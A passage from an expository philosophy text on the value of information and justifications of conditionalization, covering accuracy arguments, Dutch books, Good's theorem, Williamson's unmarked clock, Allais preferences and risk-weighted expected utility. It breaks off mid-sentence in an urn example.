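Even someone who never bets has reason to care whether their probabilities are good. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, start from the idea that a way of updating is epistemically rational if and only if one can reasonably expect it to have epistemically good results. They assign the agent an epistemic utility that depends on the agent's probabilities and the true state, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

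The quadratic penalty is a simple example of such a score. It is the squared loss used earlier in the problem of naming a number. The table shows four plans for what to believe and the expected penalty of each under the prior.

| Plan for belief | Probability of a win after a forecast of a win | Probability of a win after a forecast of a loss | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
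| Overreact to a forecast of a win | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| Ignore the forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Conditionalize on the opposite forecast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.430 |

The proof has the same structure as the one for acts. The expected score of an updating plan is a sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence e, and each term depends only on the posterior that the plan assigns to that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement *Proof of Theorem 12* considers a single term, which is P(e) times the posterior's expected score, calculated with the probabilities conditional on e. If every set of probabilities assigns itself a better expected score than it assigns any other set, then the conditional probabilities have a better expected score than any other posterior.

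This condition on scores is called strict propriety, and the argument requires it. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance from the truth rather than its square. An agent whose conditional probability is 0.7 would then face an expected penalty of 0.42 if it adopted 0.7 but only 0.3 if it adopted 1, so the best plan would be to become certain that the horse will win. Defenders of strict propriety can reply that such a score is a bad measure of accuracy, because someone with a probability of 0.7 could improve their expected score by becoming certain without learning anything. That seems right, but it means the argument will persuade only those who already think that only evidence should change an agent's probabilities.

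The arguments from accuracy and from betting are closely related. After a forecast of a win, an agent that adopts *q* instead of *p* raises its expected quadratic penalty by (*q* − *p*)², which is twice its expected loss on a ticket with a random price. One could therefore treat the quadratic penalty as a summary of how well the agent's probabilities would serve it over a range of bets. The accuracy theorem is strict in every case because any difference between *q* and *p* worsens the expected value of a strictly proper score, whereas it changes the agent's choice on a single bet only if the price lies between *q* and *p*.

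*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) does not rely on plans. It assumes that an agent should maximize expected utility calculated over only the states compatible with its evidence. For acts, this quantity is the term g(a, e). For the choice of a posterior, with accuracy measured by a strictly proper measure, maximizing it leads to the conditional probabilities. Unlike the arguments about plans, an argument of this kind applies to the agent after the evidence has arrived. But its premise already requires the agent to weigh the remaining states in the same proportions as before. That is most of what conditionalization requires, so somebody who doubted conditionalization would have little reason to accept the premise.

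David Lewis gave an argument, published in 1999, in which the loss is certain rather than merely expected. It uses a diachronic Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent accepts at different times and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bookmaker meets the agent that plans to overreact. Before the forecast, the bookmaker buys from it, for 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if the horse wins, with the sale cancelled if the tipster forecasts a loss. The agent thinks this price is fair. If the tipster forecasts a win, the bookmaker sells the agent the same ticket for 0.9, which the agent now thinks is fair. The tickets cancel out and the agent has lost 0.2. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a side bet at the start that pays the agent 0.12 if the forecast is a win and costs it 0.08 if the forecast is a loss. This bet is fair because the agent gives a forecast of a win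 a probability of 0.4. The agent now ends up 0.08 poorer whatever the forecast and whatever the horse does. The bookmaker has to know how the agent will update but doesn't need inside knowledge of the race. An agent that plans to conditionalize is safe because it would buy the ticket back at the same price it sold it for.

The Dutch book argument is weaker if an updating plan may allow more than one response to the same evidence. Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She gives Panama City a probability of 60 percent and Pensacola 20 percent, and splits the remaining 20 between two towns outside Florida. A friend is about to tell her whether the storm hit Florida. If it did, conditionalizing would give Panama City 75 percent and Pensacola 25. Her rule instead lets her adopt either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, and it allows a similar choice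 if the storm hit elsewhere. She never conditionalizes, yet no series of bets guarantees her a loss. Her prior is a weighted average of the posteriors that the rule allows, so it is as if she conditionalized on both the friend's answer and which response she turned out to have. Pettigrew shows that once such rules are allowed, the Dutch book argument establishes only that she must become certain of the evidence.

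Expected utility can do better here, though that depends on how we value a rule with several responses. If we give the meteorologist beliefs on which her response is a clue about the storm, her rule passes this test too. If her response is random and unrelated to the storm, the rule's value is an average of the values of its possible responses, and conditionalizing is at least as good as each response. For example, if chance takes her to 80 percent and she buys a ticket on Panama City at 0.78, her expected loss is 0.03, given that the storm hit Florida. Pettigrew obtains a similar result for rules that permit several responses without a chance mechanism, but only by valuing them at the plain average of their responses, which is harder to justify.

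### Can Bayes's rule be derived from preferences?

Economists usually argue for conditionalization, which they call Bayes's rule or Bayesian updating, from a requirement on preferences called dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences after the evidence agree with the plan it preferred before. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call this requirement the primary justification for conditionalization. The derivation also needs a premise that economists call consequentialism, which says that once the agent has learned *e*, it is indifferent to what its options would have yielded in states where *e* is false. This premise is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, pairs it with dynamic consistency as the basis of backward induction,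 the method of solving a problem from its last decision to its first.

Suppose the agent compares two contracts before the forecast. Neither pays anything if the tipster forecasts a loss. If he forecasts a win, the first pays 1 if the horse wins, and the second pays 0.7 for certain. By the prior, the first is worth 0.28 and the second is worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the agent is indifferent. Now the tipster forecasts a win. By dynamic consistency the agent should still be indifferent, and by consequentialism it should judge the contracts only by what they pay from now on. So a ticket that pays 1 if the horse wins is now worth 0.7 to the agent. If the agent still maximizes expected utility and its utilities haven't changed, its probability for a win must be 0.7. The same comparison works for any proposition and any evidence with positive probability.

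It matters that the two contracts pay the same if the forecast is a loss. Hanany and Klibanoff explain why with an agent that divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. When one of the events turns out to be true, the agent would rather have staked everything on it. That preference is consistent with the agent's original choice, because staking everything on that event would have meant giving up the other bets, and the original division may have been the best available. Their version of dynamic consistency therefore requires only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the available alternatives that agree with it wherever *e* is false.

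Even this weak requirement is enough under expected utility. Hanany and Klibanoff consider rules that keep utilities fixed and give no probability to the states that the evidence excludes. They prove that Bayes's rule is the only one of these that makes an expected-utility maximizer dynamically consistent without letting its new preferences depend on which options were available beforehand.

Savage came close to a defence of updating. He defines a person's preference between two acts given an event as their preference between the acts once both are altered to agree outside the event. His sure-thing principle ensures that it doesn't matter how they agree, and the resulting preferences correspond to conditional probabilities. But the person has all of these preferences now. By defining conditional preference this way, Savage assumes the agreement between earlier and later preferences that such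 a defence has to establish. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from one set of axioms for a conditional decision problem. Ghirardato describes this as the first explicit proof, in a fully subjective framework, of connections between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating.

Together, the two premises imply the sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two plans that differ only if *e* is true doesn't depend on what they both prescribe if *e* is false. Suppose that before any evidence an agent prefers the plan "*a* if *e*, otherwise *c*" to the plan "*b* if *e*, otherwise *c*". By dynamic consistency, it will prefer *a* to *b* if it learns *e*. By consequentialism, this later preference doesn't depend on *c*, so it would be the same if some other act *d* replaced *c*. By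 dynamic consistency again, the agent must already prefer "*a* if *e*, otherwise *d*" to "*b* if *e*, otherwise *d*". Anyone who thinks it can be reasonable to violate the sure-thing principle must therefore reject one of the two premises, and with it this argument for Bayes's rule.

Wei Dai also questioned the premises in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, a post of November 2009. Three months earlier, Dai had proposed updateless decision theory. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it as the theory that an agent should follow the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to its prior. An agent that makes updateless choices in this way automatically satisfies dynamic consistency, because it always acts on the plan that was best in advance. So if it ever does something that an updating agent with the same prior and utilities would regard as a mistake,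 it must violate the premise of consequentialism, and payoffs in states that its evidence has ruled out must still be affecting its choice.

At the racetrack, the updateless agent and the updating agent always place the same bets. The updateless agent maximizes the whole sum that makes up a plan's expected utility, and the updating agent maximizes only the term that its evidence leaves, but their bets agree because the terms are separate. The agents can disagree only if a plan's expected utility doesn't divide into separate terms. When they do disagree, dynamic consistency and consequentialism recommend different acts, and the derivation can't show which principle to give up, because it assumes both.

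### What do the results assume?

The case for planning to conditionalize and the proof of Good's theorem both rely on the first six of these assumptions, but only the proof of Good's theorem relies on the seventh.

1. Payoffs depend only on the state and the act taken there. The derivation writes the payoff as u(f(e), s), which leaves out what the plan prescribes after other evidence. If somebody rewards the agent for what it would have done after a different forecast, one term of the sum contains two of the plan's acts, and the agent can no longer maximize the terms separately.

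2. Acts and states are independent. The formula uses the same P(s) for every plan. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, develops a theory in which the probabilities do depend on the action, and the agent still updates them by Bayes's rule. The accuracy argument needs a parallel assumption, that the truth doesn't depend on what the agent plans to believe, and Horowitz's salamander violates it.

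3. Observing changes only the agent's beliefs. It is free, and it leaves the states, the available acts and the payoffs as they were. Costello's test of his match breaks this assumption.

4. The evidence forms a partition. Each state then belongs to exactly one term of the sum, and the agent learns which member of the partition is true and nothing more. Schoenfield (2017), in examining Greaves and Wallace's argument, points out that conditionalizing presupposes that what someone learns can be uniquely characterized as a proposition.

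5. The agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did earlier in the problem. Otherwise it might face the same decision twice without being able to tell, and a single state would no longer contain a single use of f(e). It might also lose evidence on which its plan relied.

6. The agent has one prior and fixed utilities, and maximizes expected utility. The plan's value is a sum over states only because expected utility is. The utilities must also be the same before and after the evidence. Siniscalchi (2011) makes the corresponding assumption, that the agent's attitudes to risk don't change, when he describes how Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency.

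7. The agent is certain that it will update as planned. The value of an observation depends on this, but the ranking of plans does not.

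## What if the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned?

Suppose the tipster gives his forecast over a crackling loudspeaker. The agent thinks it heard him predict a win, but it isn't sure and can't describe exactly what it heard. It can't conditionalize on either forecast, because that would make it certain which forecast he gave. Good's theorem still holds under this kind of uncertainty, but it can fail if the agent learns something definite and can't tell what it has learned.

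### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases like the loudspeaker. Suppose an experience changes the probabilities of the members of a partition, e₁, e₂ and so on, to new values q₁, q₂ and so on. Suppose also that it leaves every probability conditional on a member as it was. The new probability of any proposition *h* is then

P_new(h) = Σ qᵢ × P(h | eᵢ).

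If listening leaves the agent 80 percent confident that the forecast was a win, its probability that the horse will win becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Conditionalization is the special case in which the agent gives probability 1 to one of the possible forecasts.

Paul Graves extended Good's theorem to agents that follow Jeffrey's rule, in a paper published in 1989. As Skyrms explains the argument, the agent may be unable to describe the noise, but it can describe in advance the probabilities that the noise might leave it with. These descriptions form a partition, since the agent will end up with exactly one set of probabilities. The theorem then goes through with the descriptions in place of the evidence, provided that the agent satisfies a condition Skyrms calls M:

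P(h | my later probabilities will be *r*) = r(h).

The agent's current probability for *h*, given that its later probability for *h* will be 0.6, is 0.6. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named this condition the Reflection Principle.

Suppose the agent expects to end up either 80 percent or 20 percent confident that the forecast was a win. Its prior for that forecast is 0.4, so by M the chance of ending up at 80 percent must be one third. If it ends up at 80 percent, its probability that the horse will win is 0.6, and it bets with an expected gain of 0.2. Otherwise its probability is 0.3 and it declines the bet. Listening to the loudspeaker is therefore worth (1/3) × 0.2, or about 0.067, compared with 0.16 for a forecast the agent can hear clearly.

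M is enough for the theorem because it has two consequences. First, the prior is the weighted average of the possible posteriors, as the earlier proof from convexity requires. Second, given that the posterior will be *r*, every act has the same expected value under the prior as under *r*. The proof can therefore value each posterior by what the agent will expect once it has that posterior, because the prior gives the same expectation of what the agent will get.

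An example from Pettigrew shows that posteriors can average to the prior and still lead to bad decisions. Someone who is 50 percent confident of rain will become certain it is dry if it is raining, and certain it is raining if it is dry. The two posteriors average to the prior of 50 percent, but this person would always dress for the wrong weather.

Skyrms points out that the agent might even think the problem over without observing anything. As long as M holds, the agent should expect to choose at least as well afterwards as before.

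### The unmarked clock

The philosopher Timothy Williamson described a clock with no marks on its face and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 evenly spaced directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer who glances at the clock can reliably narrow the hand's position down only to the true one and its two neighbors. On a natural view, the observer learns the strongest proposition it can reliably get right, so if the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54.

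Ahmed and Salow use the clock as a counterexample to Good's theorem. The agent begins with a probability of 1/60 for each position of the hand. It can buy one of two 60-cent bets, or neither. ODD pays $1 if the hand points to an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it points to an even number. Without looking, the agent values each bet at 50 − 60 = −10 cents, so it buys neither.

Now suppose the agent glances at the clock while the hand is at 53 and conditionalizes on what it learns. The table gives the profit in cents on each bet.

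| Position | Probability after the glance | ODD | EVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1/3 | −60 | +40 |
| 53 | 1/3 | +40 | −60 |
| 54 | 1/3 | −60 | +40 |
| Expected profit | | −26.7 | +6.7 |

The agent buys EVEN and loses 60 cents, since 53 is odd. If the hand were at an even number, two of the three remaining positions would be odd, so the agent would buy ODD and lose 60 cents again. The agent can work out beforehand that it will always buy the losing bet. By its prior, then, looking is worth −60 cents, even though it is free and the agent never learns anything false.

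The proof of Good's theorem fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. In the proof, each state belongs to exactly one piece of evidence, but on the clock each position belongs to three. When the hand is at 53, the agent buys EVEN because EVEN would win at 52 and 54. But at 52 or 54 the agent would have different evidence and would buy ODD, so it wouldn't get those wins.

The agent could avoid this problem if it knew what its evidence was. It learns that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54 only if the hand is at 53, so if it knew it had learned this, it could infer the exact position. But as Ahmed and Salow describe the case, the agent can receive this evidence without knowing that it has. For all it knows, the hand is at 52 and its evidence is that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53.

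The clock also violates M, because given that its later probabilities will be divided equally among 52, 53 and 54, the agent is now certain that the hand is at 53. The posteriors still average to the prior. After looking, the agent always expects a profit of 6.7 cents. Skyrms and others define the value of information as the average of these later expectations. This agrees with the usual definition when evidence is true and forms a partition, but on the clock it counts a sure loss of 60 cents as a gain. Pettigrew prefers the usual definition for this reason.

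The same glance can be useful for other decisions. Suppose the bets are on whether the hand is between 0 and 29 or between 30 and 59, at the same prices. At most positions the glance shows which bet will win, and at the boundaries it leaves open two positions on the correct side and one on the wrong side. The agent always buys the winning bet, so looking is worth 40 cents. Pettigrew discusses a proposal on which a change in probabilities counts as genuine learning only if the agent would welcome it before every decision. The clock is a problem for this proposal because a glance rules out 57 of the 60 positions, which certainly seems like learning.

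### Can an agent always tell what its evidence is?

One objection is that Ahmed and Salow have misdescribed the clock, because people can always tell what their evidence is. They reply that this claim is natural, but it conflicts with their description of the glance, which is natural too. They don't try to settle which is right. Good's theorem was supposed to be a platitude, and it isn't one if it depends on a disputed claim about inexact perception. This reply shows that the theorem is less obvious than it looked, but not that free information ever really hurts. Someone who is confident that evidence is always recognizable can keep the theorem and look for another model of the glance.

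Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can act on probabilities it is unaware of, using the ancient example of Chrysippus's dog. The dog comes to a place where three paths meet, finds no scent of its quarry on two of them, and sets off down the third. It acts rationally given what it believes, even if it has no beliefs about its beliefs. A variant of the clock example answers the weaker objection that an agent must at least know what it prefers. Suppose the agent gets a slightly longer look when the hand is at an odd number, long enough to identify the position but not to notice the extra time. It will then prefer ODD wherever the hand is, and it can know this both before and after looking. Looking is still a mistake, because it leads to an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60.

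A third objection is that a glance at 53 would leave the agent more confident of 53 than of its neighbors. If its probabilities for 52, 53 and 54 were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it would buy the winning bet. But the example can work with unequal probabilities. If each neighbor has a probability above 0.25, there is a price at which the agent buys the losing bet after looking and buys nothing without looking. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, 55 cents is such a price. These probabilities would be reasonable for someone who has often guessed the position at a glance, has been right about one time in three, and has never missed by more than one.

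### How much overlap is too much?

Evidence can overlap without making it harmful to look. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that he first circulated in 1989, gives three conditions that are weaker than requiring a partition:

- The evidence is true.
- If the agent's evidence leaves a state open, then in that state the agent's evidence would rule out everything that its actual evidence rules out.
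- Any two possible pieces of evidence either have no states in common or are such that one contains the other.

If all three conditions hold, an agent that takes its evidence at face value, conditionalizes on it and maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation under its prior, than it would have without the evidence. Geanakoplos also proves a converse, that if any of the conditions fails, then for some prior and some decision the agent would do better with a coarser partition as its source of information.

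In one of his examples, the ozone layer may be disintegrating, in which case it emits gamma rays. Scientists would notice the rays and work out the cause, but if there were no rays, they wouldn't notice the absence and would remain unsure. Their two possible pieces of evidence overlap, but one contains the other. Suppose each state has probability one half, and a bet pays 1 if the layer is disintegrating and loses 2 if it isn't. Without evidence, the scientists decline the bet. With it, they bet if they detect the rays and decline otherwise, so the evidence raises their expected payoff from 0 to 0.5.

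Another agent learns "*a* or *b*" in state *a*, "*b*" in state *b*, and "*b* or *c*" in state *c*. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails because "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*" overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the prior probabilities are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and a bet pays 1 in *b* and loses 1 in the other states. Whatever the agent learns, its probability for *b* rises to at least 3/5, so it always bets. Always betting has an expected value of 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7 by the prior, and without the evidence the agent would decline the bet. The clock violates both the second and third conditions. At 53 the agent can't rule out that the hand is at 54, but if it were at 54, the agent couldn't rule out 55.

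Geanakoplos disagrees with Ahmed and Salow about what has gone wrong in such cases. Geanakoplos treats overlapping evidence as a sign of faulty information processing, since an agent that understood its own situation could infer more from each signal and would end up with a partition. Ahmed and Salow think that an agent without such faults could still face the problem with the clock, because the problem comes from the agent's eyesight rather than its reasoning.

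Geanakoplos's conditions cover every prior and every decision. For an agent with a given prior, the exact condition is Total Trust, which Kevin Dorst and colleagues published in 2021. In Pettigrew's example, an agent that supposes it will later expect at least 5 millimeters of rain in Santiago next May should expect at least 5 millimeters on that supposition. The same must hold for every quantity and every threshold. Total Trust holds if and only if the agent never expects to lose by getting the evidence before deciding, whatever the decision. It is weaker than M. The ozone scientists violate M because, given that they will still be unsure, they should now be certain that the layer is intact. Total Trust fails in the clock example because the agent, supposing that it will later expect to profit from ODD, now expects ODD to lose 60 cents.

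### Two ways to carry out a plan for belief

The clock also raises a problem for conditionalization itself. Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument, like the argument about plans for acting, assumes that the evidence forms a partition. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that in general the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to respond to learning *e* by conditionalizing on the proposition that one learned *e*, instead of on *e*.

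The reason is that propositions of the form "I learned *e*" always form a partition, even if the pieces of evidence overlap. The expected score of a plan for belief therefore divides into separate terms again, so the earlier proof applies to them. On the clock, an agent that learns that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54 would become certain that it is at 53. Its quadratic penalty for the proposition that the number is odd would be 0. The penalty would be 0.25 for an agent that ignored the glance and (2/3)², or about 0.44, for one that conditionalized in the ordinary way.

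It is unclear whether anyone could follow this plan. An agent that could identify the exact position would not have needed the plan. If rationality requires following it, then a rational agent is always certain of what it has learned, which many philosophers think is too much to ask.

Zendejas Medina argues that the requirement comes from a misunderstanding of what it means to carry out a plan. On one reading, an agent that learns *e* should carry out the plan it thought best for the case in which *e* is true; on the other, the plan it thought best for the case in which it learns *e*. The readings agree when the agent is certain in advance that it will learn *e* if and only if *e* is true. Otherwise they can differ, and Schoenfield's result leads to a new updating rule only on the second reading.

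Zendejas Medina defends the first reading with an example from poker. A player decides that the best plan is to raise if she has the strongest hand. The next card gives her the strongest hand, but she can't see the other players' cards, and everything she knows suggests that someone else is ahead. Intuitively, she isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that the plan's condition is met. Likewise, the agent at the clock has learned that the clock's hand is at 52, 53 or 54, but it hasn't learned that this is what it learned, so it needn't carry out its plan for that case.

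The positive argument has two premises. The first is that learning *e* gives the agent no reason to change its mind about what to do if *e* is true, because it rules out none of the states in which *e* is true. The second is that an agent should carry out its preferred plan for a condition once its evidence entails that condition. So an agent that learns *e* should do what it already thought best for *e*. Given standard assumptions about how to compare plans, this is the plan with the highest expected utility conditional on *e*, so the agent should conditionalize on *e* whether or not it can tell that *e* is its evidence. Zendejas Medina admits to having no argument against someone who doubts that agents need to stick to their plans at all.

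This rescues conditionalization, but looking at the clock still isn't safe. When the hand is at 53, three of the agent's plans have true conditions. The plans for "51, 52 or 53" and "53, 54 or 55" are to buy ODD, which would win. But the agent has learned only "52, 53 or 54", and its plan for that condition is to buy EVEN. Each plan is best for its own condition, but the conditions overlap, so the plans don't combine into a single plan for the whole problem. Zendejas Medina's agent can therefore be rational at every step and still be sure beforehand that looking will cost it 60 cents.

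### What survives when evidence overlaps?

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. A question here is a partition whose members are the possible complete answers.

Let *M* be a finite set of available acts and *Q* a question. Let *M^Q* be the set of all plans that assign an act in *M* to each answer. For each act *a* in *M*, one of these plans assigns *a* to every answer, like the racetrack plan of betting whatever the forecast. This constant plan has the same payoff as *a* in every state, so the agent loses none of its original options when it chooses from *M^Q* instead of *M*. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it, so

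max V(f) over plans *f* in *M^Q* ≥ max V(a) over acts *a* in *M*,

where V is any function that gives each option a value. V doesn't have to be expected utility. The agent only needs preferences that are consistent enough for numbers to represent them.

The agent doesn't have to learn the answer for this to work. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who bets on a coin through a computer that can detect what the coin is made of. The person can instruct the computer to bet differently depending on the material, without ever learning what it is. But the answers must form a partition. An instruction to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive is impossible to follow when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive.

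Looking at the clock makes the agent's bet depend on where the hand is, but in the worst possible way. Buying nothing, wherever the hand is, would be better, and a machine that detected the position and bought the matching bet would do better still, making 40 cents every time. To get from the principle to Good's theorem, we also have to assume that every observation completely answers some question, and that an agent that learns the answer will then do what the best plan prescribes. The clock violates the first assumption. The principle is secure because it supports only having more plans to choose from, and doesn't settle whether an agent that will make up its mind later should look.

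### Agents that doubt their own updating

An agent at the clock always conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility. Some other agents have reason to avoid information because they expect to use it badly. Besides the prisoner with the worm in his brain, Skyrms describes a compulsive loser, who conditionalizes correctly but chooses the act with the lowest expected utility. At the racetrack the loser would place the same bets as the prisoner, so the tip is worth −0.36 to the loser too.

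Information can have negative expected value even if the agent only suspects that it will fail in this way. If the racetrack agent thinks it will respond like the prisoner with probability ε and correctly otherwise, the tip is worth 0.16 × (1 − ε) − 0.36 × ε, which is negative when ε is above about 0.31.

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nearly everyone should have some doubt of this kind. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize, which is different from actually conditionalizing. Whether it will do so is an empirical matter. A stroke might prevent it, and psychologists have found that people often neglect base rates or commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking a fair coin is due for tails after it lands heads. If an agent gave such failures zero probability and updated by conditionalizing, it could never raise that probability,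 even after learning that it had just swallowed a drug that causes them.

In Neth's first example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can choose not to bet. Before choosing, she can find out how the first toss lands. She gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case she will become 90 percent confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and will bet on it. By her prior, that bet is worth −$0.50, so finding out is worth −ε/2 dollars. She should therefore not find out, even if she would have reasoned perfectly.

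The first toss is irrelevant in that example, so Ann gives up nothing by ignoring it. In a second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and after one toss Ann should be two-thirds confident that the next will match it. A modest bet pays $1 or loses $1, and a reckless one pays $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes, she makes the modest bet and expects to gain about $0.33. If she overreacts, she makes the reckless bet, which by her prior is worth −$2. Neth supposes that she overreacts by becoming 0.9 confident, but the two bets tie at exactly 0.9, so she must be slightly more confident than that to prefer the reckless one. If ε is her probability of overreacting, learning the result of the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, so she should refuse to learn it if ε is above one in seven.

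Neth proves that if an agent has some doubt about whether it will conditionalize, there is a decision before which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which act is actually best. Under this assumption, such doubts can never make information more valuable. Without it, they could, because the agent might depart from conditionalization by being somehow clairvoyant.

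Neth thinks this explains some familiar behavior. Teachers grade essays without looking at the names, investors avoid checking their portfolios every day, and some people avoid medical tests, all because they expect to give what they learn too much weight. These explanations are plausible, but the theorem guarantees only that refusal is best for some decision, which the agent may never face. A small doubt also makes little difference in most decisions. In the second example, Ann should still look at the first toss if she thinks there is a 10 percent chance she will overreact.

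Ann has another remedy besides refusing to look if she can instruct a computer to place the modest bet on whichever side the first toss lands. She then expects $0.33 however likely she is to overreact, because she makes no decision after the toss.

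## What if the agent does not maximize expected utility with a single prior?

Ann avoids information because she doubts that she will reason well. Some agents have a reason to avoid information even if they are certain to conditionalize and then choose the act they think best. These agents differ from the agent in Good's theorem in how they value acts or in the kind of prior they have.

### The Allais choices

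In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which most people's preferences don't fit expected utility. Ahmed and Salow use them as their other counterexample to Good's theorem. Someone holds one of the 100 tickets in a fair lottery and has to choose between a risky and a safe schedule of prizes. Tickets 12 to 100 win nothing if the lottery is lean and $1 million each if it is generous. The table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

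| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean lottery, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lean lottery, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous lottery, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Generous lottery, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer the risky schedule in the lean lottery and the safe one in the generous lottery. In the lean lottery they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In the generous lottery the safe schedule guarantees $1 million.

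No utilities can make both choices maximize expected utility. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both schedules, so in either lottery the risky schedule's advantage over the safe one is

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) − 0.11 × u(1).

If this is positive, the risky schedule is better in both lotteries, and if it is negative, the safe one is.

Suppose a woman with the usual preferences can find out for free, before choosing, whether her ticket number is above 11. If it is, the two schedules pay the same and she won't care which she has. If it is 11 or lower, the risky schedule gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million and the safe one gives her $1 million for certain. This is true in both lotteries, so she will have the same preference in both. If she then prefers the risky schedule, she will take it in the generous lottery, where she now prefers the safe one. If she then prefers the safe schedule,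 she will take it in the lean lottery, where she now prefers the risky one. So in at least one lottery she should refuse to look, because looking would lead her to a schedule that she now thinks worse and would gain her nothing if her number is above 11.

These preferences violate the independence axiom, the form of Savage's sure-thing principle that follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism. The axiom requires her to ignore what tickets 12 to 100 pay, since both schedules pay the same on them.

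### Risk-weighted expected utility

Several theories of rational choice give up independence. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent may care about how an act's payoffs are spread out, as well as about their average. Let u₁ to uₙ be the possible payoffs of an act, from worst to best. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + Σ r(P(payoff is at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁),

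where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², uncertain improvements count for less, and an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 2.5.

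This agent can have the Allais preferences, for example if r(x) = x² and winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lean lottery | 0.0200 | 0.0121 |
| Generous lottery | 0.9901 | 1 |
| Either lottery, once the agent knows the number is 11 or lower | 1.65 | 1 |

In the generous lottery, the agent would take the safe schedule if it did not look, but the risky one if it looked and found that its number was 11 or lower. Looking therefore leaves it with the risky schedule, and the value of the information, judged in advance, is 0.9901 − 1 = −0.0099. In the lean lottery, the agent takes the risky schedule whether or not it looks, so the information is worth nothing.

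### The best plan for belief

The same attitude to risk affects which plan for belief looks best. *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2020) applies Buchak's formula to accuracy. The quadratic penalty isn't strictly proper for an agent that weights risk this way, so the paper uses penalties that are. For r(x) = x², one such penalty divides the squared distance from the truth by the larger of *y* and 1 − *y*, where *y* is the agent's probability.

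In one of their examples, the agent will learn whether *e* is true, which it thinks is as likely as not. Its probability for *h* is 0.7 given *e* and 0.8 given that *e* is false, so its prior for *h* is 0.75. Under this penalty, the plan to conditionalize has a risk-weighted score of −0.385, and the plan to stay at 0.75 whatever happens has a score of −0.375. Staying at 0.75 is the best of all plans, even though the evidence is relevant. If the agent conditionalizes, it risks a penalty of 0.8, which it receives if it moves up to 0.8 and *h* is false. If it stays, the penalty is at most 0.75. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes will accept slightly worse results in other cases to avoid the larger penalty.

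Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that when the evidence has two possible outcomes, conditionalizing is almost never the best plan for a risk-sensitive agent. They still think the agent should conditionalize, because once it has learned *e*, the conditional probability scores best over the remaining states. This follows directly from Buchak's formula if the risk function satisfies r(xy) = r(x) × r(y), as r(x) = x² does. For other risk functions they have to adjust the formula, and they say they are unsure whether the adjustment already assumes conditionalization.

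The Allais case is their reason for letting the agent abandon its best plan. Before looking, the best plans for tickets 1 to 11 are to take the risky schedule in the lean lottery and the safe one in the generous lottery. After looking, the agent can't hold both preferences, so it must abandon one of the plans however it updates. Advocates of resolute choice, who think an agent should carry out the plan it adopted, would reject this argument.

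### Agents with many priors

An agent may also have too little information to settle on one prior. Some philosophers and statisticians represent such an agent's opinion by a set of priors, and have the agent conditionalize each prior on what it learns. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, that contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to select an urn and then draws a marble from it.

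If urn X has *k* black marbles, urn Y has 10 − *k*, so the probability of drawing black is

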